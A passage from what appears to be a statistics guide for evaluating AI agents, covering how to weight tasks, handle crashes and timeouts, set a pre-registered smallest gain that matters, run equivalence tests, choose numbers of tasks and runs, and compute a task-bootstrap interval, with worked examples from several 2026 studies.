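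Both figures are correct, one for a task picked at random and the other for a family picked at random. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes these two weightings and a compromise used by METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. The compromise divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, which would give +14 here. A team should choose among the three before seeing the results, because otherwise it could pick the one that gives the uplift it wants.

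Weighting by runs is rarely justified. Suppose that B and D cost little to run, so the team runs them 20 times per arm instead of 5 and gets the same pass rates. If it pools all the runs, the uplift rises from +20 to +35, even though the difference on each task is the same. Averaging the runs of each task first keeps the uplift at +20, and the extra runs still make the results for B and D more precise.

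The choice of what to resample doesn't determine how much weight each task gets. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a study of the software around agents, resamples whole tasks for its main intervals but weights every matched comparison equally, so tasks with more comparisons count for more. Some of its secondary intervals resample comparisons instead of tasks, so they measure a different kind of uncertainty.

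### Timeouts, crashes and missing runs

Limits on time or tokens are part of what an evaluation measures. AISI caps its shorter cybersecurity tasks at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledges that this lowers success rates. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 solved only five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, but without it the model also solved the sixth every time. Both arms should therefore have the same limit, and a run that reaches it should count as a failure. If a skill package makes the agent read so much that it runs out of tokens, the uplift estimate should include that effect.

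How to treat a crash depends on its cause. An agent that exhausts its container's memory has failed under the conditions of the test, but an outage at the model service has nothing to do with the agent, so the team can repeat the run. The team needs to set a rule for repeating runs before the evaluation starts and apply it to both arms. Repeating only the suspicious failures in the treatment arm would give that arm extra chances to pass.

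Dropping runs that have no score can bias the estimate. Suppose the three treatment failures on task E had been crashes. Without them, the agent passed two runs out of two, so the task difference goes from 0 to +60 and the uplift from +20 to +26. If nobody knows why the runs crashed, the team can calculate the uplift twice, once counting them all as failures and once counting them all as passes. Each missing run can move the uplift by at most 2 points here, so three leave a range of 6 points.

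A team can't calculate a task difference for a task with no scored runs in one arm. Leaving that task out changes which tasks the fixed-task question covers, so the team should name the omitted task next to the result.

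## Setting the smallest gain that matters before the runs

Once a team knows which tasks its claim covers, it has to set the *smallest gain that matters*, which is the uplift below which it would not adopt or report the change. The team states this threshold in percentage points before the runs and compares the whole confidence interval with it afterwards.

### Why "greater than zero" is a poor bar

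Many evaluations test only whether the uplift is significantly greater than zero. But nearly every change to an agent alters its pass rate slightly, and the standard error shrinks as tasks and runs accumulate. A large enough evaluation would therefore find a significant gain even if the true uplift were 0.3 points, which is hardly enough to justify maintaining a skill package. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of whether language models can report on their own computation, has more than 11,000 paired trials, so even an effect far too small to matter would give an interval that excludes chance. The study therefore tests whether the effect is smaller than a margin.

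In a small evaluation, the more common mistake is to read "not significant" as "no effect". *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a p-value of 0.30, which does not show that there is no effect, because the study may have been too small to detect one. AISI's two checkpoints had 3 and 6 successes in 10 attempts each. That difference was not significant either, but its 95% interval runs from about −12 to +60 points. The newer checkpoint could be slightly worse or far better, so those 20 attempts do not justify reporting "no improvement".

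Comparing the uplift with zero also leaves out what the change costs. A package that doubles the cost of every run needs a bigger gain to be worth adopting than one that adds no cost.

### Where the threshold comes from

The most direct way to set a threshold is to work out when the change pays for itself. Suppose that the skill package in the ten-task example adds 50 cents of tokens to each run, and that each task the agent completes saves the team $5 of an engineer's time. Over 100 runs, the package costs an extra $50, and ten additional successes would repay that. The break-even threshold is

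threshold = extra cost per run / value of one more success

or 0.50 / 5, which is 10 percentage points. If the team also spends $200 a month on keeping the package up to date and makes 2,000 runs a month, the cost per run rises by 10 cents and the threshold to 12 points.

A team that cannot put a monetary value on success may be able to measure how much room there is for improvement. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *PRIME*, did this for a system that supervises an agent while it checks records, such as software vulnerability reports, against an organisation's requirements. They wanted to know whether it helps to guide the agent towards checks that could still justify a stronger conclusion. On development tasks, they compared the unguided agent with a program that was given in advance the lines of checking that would succeed but still had to carry out the checks. The program scored 30.79 points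 higher on a 100-point scale. They set the minimum effect at a fifth of that gap or 5 points, whichever was larger, which gave 6.16 points. The 5-point floor keeps the threshold from becoming trivially small when the gap is small. They fixed the threshold before scoring any of the confirmatory runs, which used different families of tasks.

Sometimes a decision fixes the threshold. If a customer requires a pass rate of 60% and the baseline agent reaches 46%, the smallest gain that matters is 14 percentage points. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) describes the development of a coding agent for a competition whose public leaderboard shows the share of 58 hidden tasks that each entry solves. Nguyen required a gain of at least two leaderboard tasks, or 3.45 points.

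Other ways of setting a threshold depend less on the value of the gain. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026), which compares rules for awarding research grants, treats results within 5 citation percentile points of each other as equivalent. Five points is about 0.19 standard deviations, close to the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call a small effect. The paper acknowledges that the comparison with 0.2 does not establish how much a funding agency should care about such a difference.

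*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026), a paper on comparing probability distributions, proposes setting the threshold at the smallest effect that the test can detect with a chosen power. For an uplift estimate, this would make the threshold depend on the size of the evaluation. The ten-task example, with its standard error of 9.4 points, has 80% power only for gains of about 26 points or more. If the team used 26 points as its threshold, it would dismiss a true gain of 15 points as too small to matter just because it had few tasks. The team should set the threshold first and then work out how many tasks and runs it needs.

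### Three verdicts from one interval

The team compares the confidence interval with the threshold:

- If the lower end is above the threshold, the evaluation has established a gain that matters.
- If the whole interval is below the threshold, it has ruled such a gain out.
- If the interval contains the threshold, the result is inconclusive.

The intervals below, apart from the ten-task example, are invented to show how these verdicts differ from a test against zero.

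| 95% interval (points) | Significantly above zero? | Verdict with a 10-point threshold |
|---|---|---|
| +12 to +28 | Yes | A gain that matters |
| +1 to +7 | Yes | Such a gain ruled out |
| −4 to +6 | No | Such a gain ruled out |
| −15 to +25 | No | Inconclusive |
| +2 to +38 (ten-task example) | Yes | Inconclusive |

The ten-task estimate of +20 points is twice the 10-point threshold, but the result is still inconclusive because the interval contains the threshold. The true uplift on new tasks could be 3 points, in which case the package would cost more than it saves, or it could be 30. The interval is somewhat too narrow for ten tasks, but a wider one would also contain the threshold. For tasks A to J alone, the standard error is smaller, at 7.6 points, but the interval still runs from 5 to 35, so the evaluation has not established a 10-point gain even on those tasks.

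With the present standard error, the estimate would have to be above 28 points for the lower end of its interval to exceed the threshold. Repeating the same ten tasks would not be enough to show whether the gain on new tasks exceeds it, because even with unlimited runs, an estimate of +20 would have an interval from 9 to 31.

A team that has to decide now might reasonably adopt the package anyway, since the best estimate is well above break-even and the change is easy to reverse. But it should not tell others that it has shown that the gain is large enough to matter.

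Khosravi and Huo established a gain that matters for the larger of two models and ruled one out for the smaller. They tested guidance under four limits on the number of checks and with two kinds of task, making eight comparisons for each model. With the larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the gains ranged from 14.4 to 24.0 points, and the lowest end of any interval was 10.1, well above 6.16, the smallest gain that matters. With Qwen2.5-7B, the gains ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 points, and every interval ended below 6.16.

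### Showing that a change does little harm or makes little difference

A cheaper model or a shorter set of instructions may be worth adopting even if the pass rate falls slightly. The threshold is then a negative number. If the team would accept a loss of up to 5 points, it needs an interval whose lower end is above −5. Statisticians call this a *non-inferiority* test, and the 5 points are its margin.

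Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used such a test to study the training of small coding models. The models were trained by reinforcement learning and received a reward whenever a program they wrote passed a set of tests. The original tests accept some wrong programs, and Zhang wanted to know whether this does lasting damage. He trained one arm with the original tests and the other with a much larger set of extra tests, then compared them on 292 tasks that neither had trained on. He set the margin at 1.5 points before collecting any pilot data.

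The models trained with the extra tests did better by 0.20 points. The upper end of a one-sided 95% interval was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin, and five other ways of calculating it also gave results below the margin. Luck in one training run affects the model's results on all the tasks, so Zhang treated the run as the unit of analysis. He had only five runs per arm, so there is much less evidence than the 292 tasks might suggest. Zhang concludes only that the weak tests lowered performance by less than 1.5 points for models of this size and length of training, and says this is "not equivalence at zero". The design could not reliably detect a true loss between about 0.2 and 1.5 points.

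An *equivalence* test sets a margin on both sides of zero. It suits a team that has rewritten its scaffold and wants to show that scores have barely moved in either direction. The usual method is two one-sided tests. With margins of ±10 points, the team runs one test of whether the data rule out a loss of 10 points or more, and another of whether they rule out a gain of 10 points or more. It can claim equivalence only if both tests succeed.

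Suppose the margins are ±10 points and the estimate is +3 points with a standard error of 4. The estimate is 13 points (3.25 standard errors) above the lower margin and 7 points (1.75 standard errors) below the upper one, which gives one-sided p-values of 0.0006 and 0.04. Both are below 0.05, so the scores count as equivalent within 10 points.

The team can reach the same answer by checking whether the 90% interval, here −3.6 to +9.6, lies inside the margins. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) uses this form of the test to check simulated human responses against real ones. A 90% interval leaves 5% outside at each end, which matches the 5% error rate of each test. The true difference cannot be beyond both margins at once, so the risk of a false claim of equivalence stays at 5%. The 95% interval runs from −4.8 to +10.8 and crosses the upper margin, so a team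 should decide in advance which interval level to use for each claim.

A non-significant difference cannot replace this test, because small, noisy evaluations are the most likely to produce one. Khosravi and Huo registered a requirement that their equivalence test have at least an 80% chance of showing equivalence if guidance had no effect, and they decided in advance to draw no equivalence conclusion if it fell short. The chance was 71%, so they drew none.

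### What goes wrong when the threshold comes after the results

The ten-task interval runs from about 2 to 38 points. After seeing this interval, a team that wanted to keep the package could set the threshold at 1 point, and the package would pass. A team that wanted to drop it could set the threshold at 40 points, and the same data would rule out a gain that matters. A threshold chosen this way always gives the preferred answer, so passing it is not evidence that the gain matters.

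*Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) explains that a test at the 5% level limits the risk of a false claim for the margin the analyst specified. If the analyst moves the margin until the claim succeeds, the risk is no longer limited to 5%.

Researchers who don't set the threshold before the runs should disclose that. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* states that its margin was chosen after the preliminary results. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested methods for predicting whether an agent's run will fail and compared two groups of scores with a fixed threshold of 0.70. They defined one group before scoring and assembled the other after seeing its scores, so they label the second exploratory.

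Researchers can also report what the data exclude without declaring a verdict. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied the effect of replacing an older version of a language model with a newer one as the judge of research proposals. In one test, they gave both versions the same facts about each proposal to see whether this would close the gap between their scores. The gap changed by 0.06 standard deviations, and the 90% interval excluded changes of 0.143 or more. Because Zhang and Yang obtained the 0.143 from the data, as the narrowest margin that would contain the interval, they call it an "exclusion bound" and do not claim equivalence.

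An exclusion bound is useful only if it is small enough to inform a decision. When Zhang and Yang tried to replicate another result with 33 proposals, they estimated a change of −0.08 standard deviations and could exclude only changes above 0.43. They describe such a result as inconclusive in their appendix but call it null in the main text. In the ten-task example, the 90% interval excludes only uplifts above about 35 points, which would not help anyone decide whether to adopt the package.

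### A registered rule on new tasks

Three times, Nguyen built several variants of his competition agent, ran them on the same 48 tasks and picked the one that solved the most. The top variant in such a comparison tends to score lower on new tasks, so he tested each winner once more on tasks outside the 48. Before each test, he registered the variant, the tasks, the analysis and the rule for passing.

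The rule required a gain of at least 3.45 points and a one-sided p-value of at most 0.025, with code repositories as the independent units. At least three repositories had to improve, and the gain had to stay positive when any one repository was left out. The new version could take at most 1.2 times as long as the baseline and could not cause more infrastructure errors than the baseline did. The first test also limited how much any one repository could lose.

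| Candidate | Lead in the screen (points) | New tasks | Runs solved, candidate and baseline | Gain (points) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +6.2 | 72 | 62 and 63 of 288 | −0.35 | 0.60 |
| Second | +1.0 | 128 | 101 and 103 of 512 | −0.39 | 0.60 |
| Third | +5.2 | 128 | 118 and 97 of 512 | +4.10 | 0.04 |

The third candidate gained more than the required 3.45 points but missed the required p-value, so Nguyen reports it as "not confirmed". Without a registered rule, Nguyen could easily have reported a gain of 4.1 points with a p-value below 0.05.

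Nguyen also makes clear that this failure does not show that the candidate has no effect. According to the estimate in the registration, a test of this size would detect a true gain of the required size only about half the time. A much larger test would not have improved those odds, because the rule requires the estimate itself to reach 3.45 points. If the true gain is exactly 3.45, the estimate will fall short about half the time, however many runs there are.

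The rule is also weaker than the interval rule in one respect. It compares the estimate with 3.45 points but uses the p-value only to test the gain against zero, so a candidate could pass while its interval still included gains too small to matter. A rough conversion of the p-value gives the third candidate a 95% interval from −0.5 to +8.7 points, which is inconclusive under the interval rule whether the threshold is zero or 3.45.

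The verdict also depends on whether the question is about these 128 tasks or about other repositories. With only run noise counted, the difference has a standard error of 1.44 points, so the gain is 2.9 standard errors above zero. Nguyen concludes that the two versions very probably differ on the 128 tasks, but that the results from the 19 repositories do not yet show that the gain would carry over to others. Even for the 128 tasks, the interval of about 1.3 to 6.9 points includes 3.45.

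### What to write down before the runs

A team could adjust other choices besides the threshold after seeing the results, so a written plan should cover at least six things, shown here for the ten-task example.

| Choice | Plan for the ten-task example |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the package raise the pass rate on new tasks built like A to J? |
| Unit | The task, with equal weight for each |
| Threshold | +10 points, the break-even gain |
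| Interval method | 95% interval for the mean task difference, allowing for only ten tasks |
| Exclusions | Repeat a run only after an outage at the model service; count timeouts and agent crashes as failures; drop no task |
| Stopping rule | Five runs per arm on every task, then one analysis |

The rule on exclusions helps prevent false positives. Nguyen simulated experiments in which the candidate had no effect, and the candidate passed his rule in fewer than 2% of them. When he simulated dropping the worst tasks after seeing the outcomes, it passed in 32% of experiments with the 72-task panel and 41% with a panel of 200 tasks. A team could easily persuade itself that it had good reasons to drop those tasks, since some of them might look broken.

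A stopping rule set before the runs also limits false positives. If a team tests for significance after each of five equal batches of data and stops at the first significant result, its risk of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. The team can still test early if the plan says when and adjusts the test for the repeated looks at the data.

It also helps to check that a working change would have a fair chance of passing. Zhang's first plan required a hand check of 24 sampled programs before the main experiment could start. He had to void that check, and its replacement failed in a way that he says was predictable from the plan's own numbers. His next version required any such check to have a calculation showing at least an 80% chance of passing if everything worked properly.

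A dated file that nobody edits afterwards may be enough for an internal decision. Zhang and Yang went further and stored digital fingerprints of their settings, prompts and analysis code before each stage, so that others could detect any later change.

Plans change, and the record should show when and why. Khosravi and Huo logged five deviations with dates and reasons. Zhang and Yang logged seventeen amendments, each written before they looked at the result it affected. Before testing his third candidate, Nguyen recorded that he was using the 128 tasks for the second time and had built the candidate after seeing the earlier result. He also notes that he did not correct the p-value of 0.04 for having run three such tests.

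### Whether the threshold is arbitrary

One objection is that these precise calculations depend on a minimum effect that somebody made up. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* points out that an analyst who wants a formal guarantee has to commit to a margin that may be hard to defend, and it raises the question of whether equivalence should be a matter of testing at all. The choices in the studies above are open to this criticism. For example, the minimum effect was set at a fifth of PRIME's measured gap of 30.79 points, but nothing about that gap requires a fifth rather than a quarter.

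Zero is also a threshold, and usually a harder one to defend, since it treats any gain as worth any cost. A rough estimate of costs and benefits at least gives others something to dispute. If somebody thinks a completed task in the ten-task example is worth $10 to the team, everyone can see why the threshold falls from 10 points to 5.

The exact number often doesn't change the verdict either. Khosravi and Huo would have reached the same verdict for the larger model with any threshold up to 10 points, and Zhang's result would have met any margin down to about 0.75. Nguyen's third candidate failed the comparison with zero, so a lower threshold would not have changed that result. If the verdict does depend on the exact number, as it would with an interval from 9 to 31 and a threshold of 10, the team should say so.

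Publishing the full interval also lets readers apply their own thresholds. A company with a cheap package and very valuable tasks might need a gain of only 1 point. If the interval of 2 to 38 were reliable with so few tasks, that company would conclude that the package is worth adopting.

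## Choosing how many tasks and how many runs

Once a team has set its threshold, it can work out, before paying for any runs, how large a gain its evaluation is likely to detect. The *minimum detectable effect* is the true uplift that a design would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. The standard formula for language-model evaluations comes from Miller's 2024 paper and needs only the two kinds of variance calculated earlier for the ten-task example.

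### The planning formula

At the 5% significance level, an estimate is significantly above zero if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors above it. But estimates scatter around the true uplift. If the true uplift were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all evaluations would fall short by bad luck. For 80% of them to succeed, the true uplift has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The minimum detectable effect is therefore 2.80 standard errors, or in full:

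minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √((variance of uplift between tasks + run noise / *K*) / *N*)

Here *N* is the number of tasks, *K* is the number of runs per task in each arm, and the run noise is the sum of the two arms' within-task variances. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84. Solving for the number of tasks gives

*N* = (2.80 / gain to be detected)² × (variance of uplift between tasks + run noise / *K*)

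so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many tasks.

In Miller's example, two models answer 198 questions. Raising *K* from 1 to 10 lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points, and unlimited runs would only lower it to 6.6. These figures use a between-question variance of 1/9, which seems to be a mistake. Miller assumes that the questions' pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5 between the models, which implies a variance of 1/12. With 1/12, the minimum detectable effect would be about 12.9 points at *K* = 1 and 6.8 at *K* = 10, so his point about repetition still holds.

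### What the ten-task design can detect

In the ten-task example, the variance of uplift between tasks is 0.031 and the run noise is 0.29. The formula gives these minimum detectable effects:

| Tasks | Runs per task in each arm | Total runs | Minimum detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 100 | 26 |
| 10 | 10 | 200 | 22 |
| 10 | Unlimited | – | 16 |
| 20 | 5 | 200 | 19 |
| 50 | 1 | 100 | 22 |
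| 70 | 5 | 700 | 10 |

Doubling the runs on the same ten tasks lowers the minimum detectable effect from 26 points to 22, while spending those extra runs on ten new tasks lowers it to 19. Repeated runs average out only run noise, while new tasks also average out the differences between tasks. Repetition helps a lot at first, because at five runs per task, run noise contributes nearly twice as much variance as the differences between tasks. The two contribute equally at about ten runs, and beyond that the differences between tasks contribute more.

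These ten tasks are too few to reliably detect a 10-point gain on new tasks, however many runs there are. Detecting a gain of that size takes about 70 tasks at five runs per arm, and at least 25 tasks with any number of runs. If the tasks come in families, even more are needed. With tasks B, D and F from one template, the standard error was 14.2 points, so the smallest reliably detectable gain with ten tasks was about 40 points.

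How much repetition helps also depends on the change being tested. A test published on the engineering blog of the job site Indeed compared prompts for step-by-step reasoning with prompts for a direct answer, using five small models on mathematics and biology questions. Each model answered every question five times with each type of prompt. For Gemma 3 12B on mathematics, 89% of the variance in single-run differences lay between questions, and using five runs instead of one narrowed the confidence interval by only 3%. For Qwen 3 8B, the between-question share was 2% and the interval narrowed by 54%. Reasoning consistently helped Gemma on particular questions, while Qwen's two scores differed by only a point and nearly all the variation was run noise. In the ten-task example, the share is about 10%, which is closer to the Qwen case.

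### When only these tasks matter

For the fixed-task question, the variance between tasks drops out of the formula and leaves

minimum detectable effect = 2.80 × √(run noise / (*N* × *K*))

In this case, the smallest detectable gain keeps shrinking toward zero as runs are added. With the ten tasks, it is about 21 points at five runs per arm, 15 at ten, and 10 at 23. A team with a regression suite can therefore get any precision it wants by adding runs. The number of runs that Bjarnason and colleagues calculated for SWE-bench Verified applies only to this case.

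A team that wants to know about a fixed set of tasks still has to repeat some of them, because one run per task doesn't show how much results vary between runs. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider a model's score on 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each, when the budget covers only 1,100 of the 4,400 runs. They run every task once and a random 220 of them a second time. If the paired runs rarely disagree, the unobserved runs probably wouldn't change the score much, and the interval around it can be narrower. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, this design gave narrower intervals on average than picking 1,100 runs at random in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

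### How far to trust the calculation

The formula assumes that the estimate follows a normal distribution and that the team knows the variances. With few tasks, neither assumption is safe. The *t* distribution accounts for the uncertainty in a standard error estimated from only ten tasks. Using it instead of the normal distribution raises the minimum detectable effect of the ten-task design from 26 points to about 30. For a design with 70 tasks, the correction adds only about two tasks to the number required.

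Uncertainty about the variances matters more. The variance of the ten task differences is 0.089, but a standard 95% interval for it is about 0.04 to 0.30. The number of tasks needed to detect a 10-point gain at five runs per arm could therefore be from 33 to more than 230. Even the floor of 16 points is doubtful, because run noise alone could produce differences between tasks as large as those observed. A team planning from a pilot this small should calculate the required number of tasks for a pessimistic variance as well as for the best estimate.

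More runs in the pilot would not solve this. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. They used two or three runs on half the problems to predict the intraclass correlation on the other half, and were off by 0.09 to 0.11 on average. Using all five runs reduced the error only to 0.08, because most of the error came from the choice of problems.

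A team can also easily put the wrong variance into the formula. Miller estimates the variance between questions from each question's average score, which is reasonable for the large numbers of runs he has in mind. With five runs, a team that entered 0.089 instead of 0.031 would count the run noise twice and conclude that the ten-task design could only detect an uplift of at least 34 points.

### Dividing a budget between tasks and runs

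If the tasks already exist, spreading a fixed number of runs over as many tasks as possible gives the most precise estimate. In the table above, running 50 tasks once per arm can detect a smaller gain than running 10 tasks five times per arm, though both use 100 runs. But if a team has to write its own tasks, a new task may cost far more than another run.

Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of runs when each problem has a fixed cost. Theirs is for the score of a single model. For an uplift, the same reasoning gives

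best *K* = √((run noise × cost of a new task) / (variance of uplift between tasks × cost of one run in each arm))

Suppose building and checking a task costs $400 and a run costs $5, so one run in each arm costs $10. With the variances from the ten-task example, the best number of runs is about 19. The table shows what a $10,000 budget would buy.

| Runs per task in each arm | Tasks affordable | Minimum detectable effect (points) |
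|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 32 |
| 5 | 22 | 18 |
| 10 | 20 | 15.3 |
| 19 | 16 | 15.0 |
| 40 | 12 | 15.8 |

Anything from 10 to 40 runs per task gives nearly the same result, so the team doesn't need to know its costs exactly. Ten runs on each of 20 tasks would probably be better here, even though 19 runs on each of 16 tasks is slightly better by the formula. The larger set covers more kinds of work, is less affected by the small-sample problem, and loses less precision if the variance between tasks is higher than the pilot estimate.

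The best number of runs is lower when each run is expensive. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) reports that single tasks in some agentic benchmarks consume hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. If a run costs $200 and a task still costs $400, the best number of runs falls to three.

Zhou and colleagues found much less benefit from repetition. Unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval for the median model by only 14%, and five runs per problem would be the best choice only if a new problem cost about as much as 88 runs. But they measured single scores, and repetition improves the precision of a single score less than that of an uplift. They also used short programming problems and a fairly low temperature, and they say that agents using tools need separate treatment.

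### Exceeding zero and exceeding a threshold

An evaluation with a minimum detectable effect of 10 points would probably show that a true 10-point gain is greater than zero, but it would rarely show that the gain is at least 10 points. With 70 tasks and a true uplift of exactly 10 points, the interval would lie above zero in about 80% of evaluations and contain 10 in about 95%, so a comparison with a 10-point threshold would nearly always be inconclusive.

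Establishing a gain that matters requires a true uplift at least 2.80 standard errors above the *threshold*. For a 10-point threshold, the ten-task design would need a true uplift of about 36 points. If the true uplift is 20 points, it is 10 points above the threshold, and the evaluation again needs about 70 tasks. If the true uplift is 12 points, the margin is only 2 points and the evaluation needs more than 1,700 tasks, which few teams could justify for a package so close to break-even. By the same calculation, an evaluation with 70 tasks has an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-point gain when there is no true uplift.

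*How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replays published benchmark results with only some of the tasks and checks how often the partial data lead to the same decision as the full benchmark. With a threshold of zero, 15% of the tasks were enough on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, while SWE-bench Verified required 90%. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software issues, even 95% of the tasks left more than a quarter of the comparisons unresolved. Raising the threshold to 5 points reduced the share of tasks needed on SWE-bench Lite to 55%, and raising it to 10 points reduced the share to 35%. A higher threshold can also increase the share needed, as on tau-bench, which tests conversational agents, where it rose from 25% at a threshold of zero to 35% at 10 points.

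### Two sets of planning figures

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) plan an experiment, which has not yet been run, to find out why agents fail on long tasks. They would stop an agent partway through a task, change the record of what it has done so far (by correcting its earlier mistakes, for example), and measure whether it then finishes more often. The main version has 288 stopping points in 144 tasks, with three runs from each point in each arm.

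That makes 864 runs per arm, or six per task. Pakhomov and Nijkamp expect an intraclass correlation of about 0.2, which gives a design effect of 2, and they assume 400 to 550 effective runs. With success rates between 40% and 60%, the standard error of a difference between arms is 3.0 to 3.5 points, and the minimum detectable effect is 8 to 10 points.

An earlier draft promised 4 to 5 points, but they withdrew that figure because it does not follow from their formula. They also raised the figure for their smaller sets of 36 to 48 stopping points from 8–12 points to at least 20. Part of the plan calls for showing equivalence within 5 points, which would need about 1,500 effective pairs. Their calculation treats the two arms as uncorrelated even though both start from the same stopping points, so measuring the correlation in a pilot could raise or lower these requirements.

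Showing that two models are equivalent within a narrow margin takes even more data. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) calculates how many benchmark questions it takes to show that a compressed model, which stores its parameters less precisely to save memory, scores within 2 points of the original. The number depends on how often only one of the two models gets a question right. Singh measured this rate in 1,707 comparisons from public records.

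| Benchmark | Typical disagreement | Questions needed for ±2 points |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 |

GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs only about a third as many questions, because compression changes fewer of its answers. An analysis that did not account for both models answering the same questions would need 7,722 questions overall instead of 1,855. Halving the equivalence margin from 2 points to 1 would quadruple the number of questions needed. In 1,207 of the 1,707 comparisons from public evaluations, the sample was too small to establish equivalence within 2 points or show a significant difference.

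Singh's figures are probably too low for the 80% power he intends. He gives each of the two one-sided tests an 80% chance of success when the models are truly equal, but equivalence requires both to succeed. One test fails when the estimate is too low and the other when it is too high, so their 20% failure rates add up to 40%, leaving about 60% power. Reaching 80% power requires about 39% more questions, nearly 2,600 instead of 1,855.

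On the same basis, and with the variances of the ten-task example, a team would need about 1,900 tasks at five runs per arm to show that a rewritten scaffold changes the pass rate by less than 2 points. To show that the difference is less than 10 points, it would need 76 tasks. A team with a few dozen tasks cannot realistically show that a change makes almost no difference on new tasks.

### Adding runs after looking at the results

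Suppose a team plans 70 tasks, gets a p-value of 0.08, and adds another 70 to see whether the result becomes significant. If the package has no effect, the first test has a 5% chance of a false positive, and testing again after a non-significant result adds to that risk. The overall risk is about 8% with two equal batches and about 14% with the five batches mentioned earlier. The extra data are as good as the first batch, but the risk rises because the team stops when random variation makes the package look effective and continues when it doesn't. Adding runs on the same tasks raises the risk for the same reason.

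A planned sequential rule uses a stricter cutoff at every look to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, recommend Pocock's method from clinical trials, in which the team fixes the number of looks in advance and applies the same cutoff at each one. The estimate has to be 2.18 standard errors from zero for two looks and 2.41 for five, instead of the 1.96 used for a single look.

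In exchange, the maximum number of tasks goes up. To keep 80% power for a 10-point gain with two looks, the team in the ten-task example would plan for 78 tasks instead of 70 and test after 39. If the true uplift is 10 points, the team has nearly an even chance of stopping at 39 and will run about 60 tasks on average. If the package does nothing, the team will almost always run all 78, unless the plan also allows stopping for futility, which means stopping when a worthwhile gain has become unlikely. Arviv and colleagues describe this rule and another for stopping once the difference is clearly within an equivalence margin.

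Their method assumes independent observations and a roughly normal test statistic. In an agent evaluation, each batch should therefore consist of whole tasks, with all their runs in both arms, taken in random order so that the early tasks are not unusually easy. Arviv and colleagues started with 600 examples and added 100 at a time. With only ten tasks, a test after five would be too unreliable to act on. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, notes that other methods, called anytime-valid, allow a test after every result. It also warns that comparing two models of similar ability may take almost the full benchmark, whichever stopping rule the team uses.

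Pilditch, at AISI, bases the decision to stop on precision instead of significance. His software ends an evaluation when the interval for a model's score is narrow enough, whether the score is high or low. In nine test settings with about 200 questions and ten planned runs per question, it would have cut the number of runs by 57% to 97% and changed the score by 0.6 points on average. These tests measured single scores on question-answering and writing benchmarks, so the reduction may be smaller when estimating uplift on agent tasks. The method requires questions in random order, and it stops less readily when a model almost never succeeds, because stopping early could miss a rare success.

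A team that has already looked at its results without a plan can treat them as a pilot. It can use them to estimate the variances and choose the number of tasks, then run the test on new tasks and leave the pilot data out of the final analysis.

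## Calculating uplift by resampling whole tasks

Once the planned runs finish, the team can calculate the uplift and its interval with the task bootstrap, which takes a few lines of code and resamples whole tasks with all their runs. Each resample simulates an evaluation with a different set of tasks, so the interval reflects how much the uplift estimate would vary with new tasks.

### The procedure

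1. Average the runs of each task within each arm.
2. Subtract the baseline average from the treatment average to get the task difference.
3. Average the task differences to get the uplift.
4. Draw as many tasks as the evaluation has, at random and with replacement, and average their differences.
5. Repeat step 4 about 10,000 times.
6. Sort the 10,000 results and read off the values that leave 2.5% below and 2.5% above.

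In pseudocode:

```
for each task x:
    d[x] = mean(treatment runs of x) - mean(baseline runs of x)
uplift = mean of d over all N tasks

repeat 10,000 times:
    draw N tasks at random, with replacement
    store the mean of d over the drawn tasks

sort the stored means
interval = from the 250th to the 9,750th
```

The program doesn't need the individual runs after the first loop, because each draw of a task includes all its runs and so gives the same difference.

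For the ten-task example, this *percentile interval* runs from +4 to +38 points. Every resampled uplift is a multiple of 2 points, and about 2.3% of them are +2 or lower, just short of the 2.5% cutoff. The lower end is usually +4 but occasionally +2, depending on the random numbers. A million resamples would make the lower end stable but would not add any information about the agent.

For a simple average, a formula gives almost the same answer:

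standard error = √(sum of (task difference − uplift)² / (*N* × (*N* − 1)))

The ten squared deviations add up to 8,000, so the standard error is √(8,000 / 90) = 9.4 points, which gives the interval of about +2 to +38 used so far. The bootstrap standard error is slightly smaller, at 8.9 points, because resampling in effect divides by *N*² instead of *N* × (*N* − 1). The difference is negligible with many tasks, but with ten or fewer it is one of several reasons why the percentile interval is too narrow.

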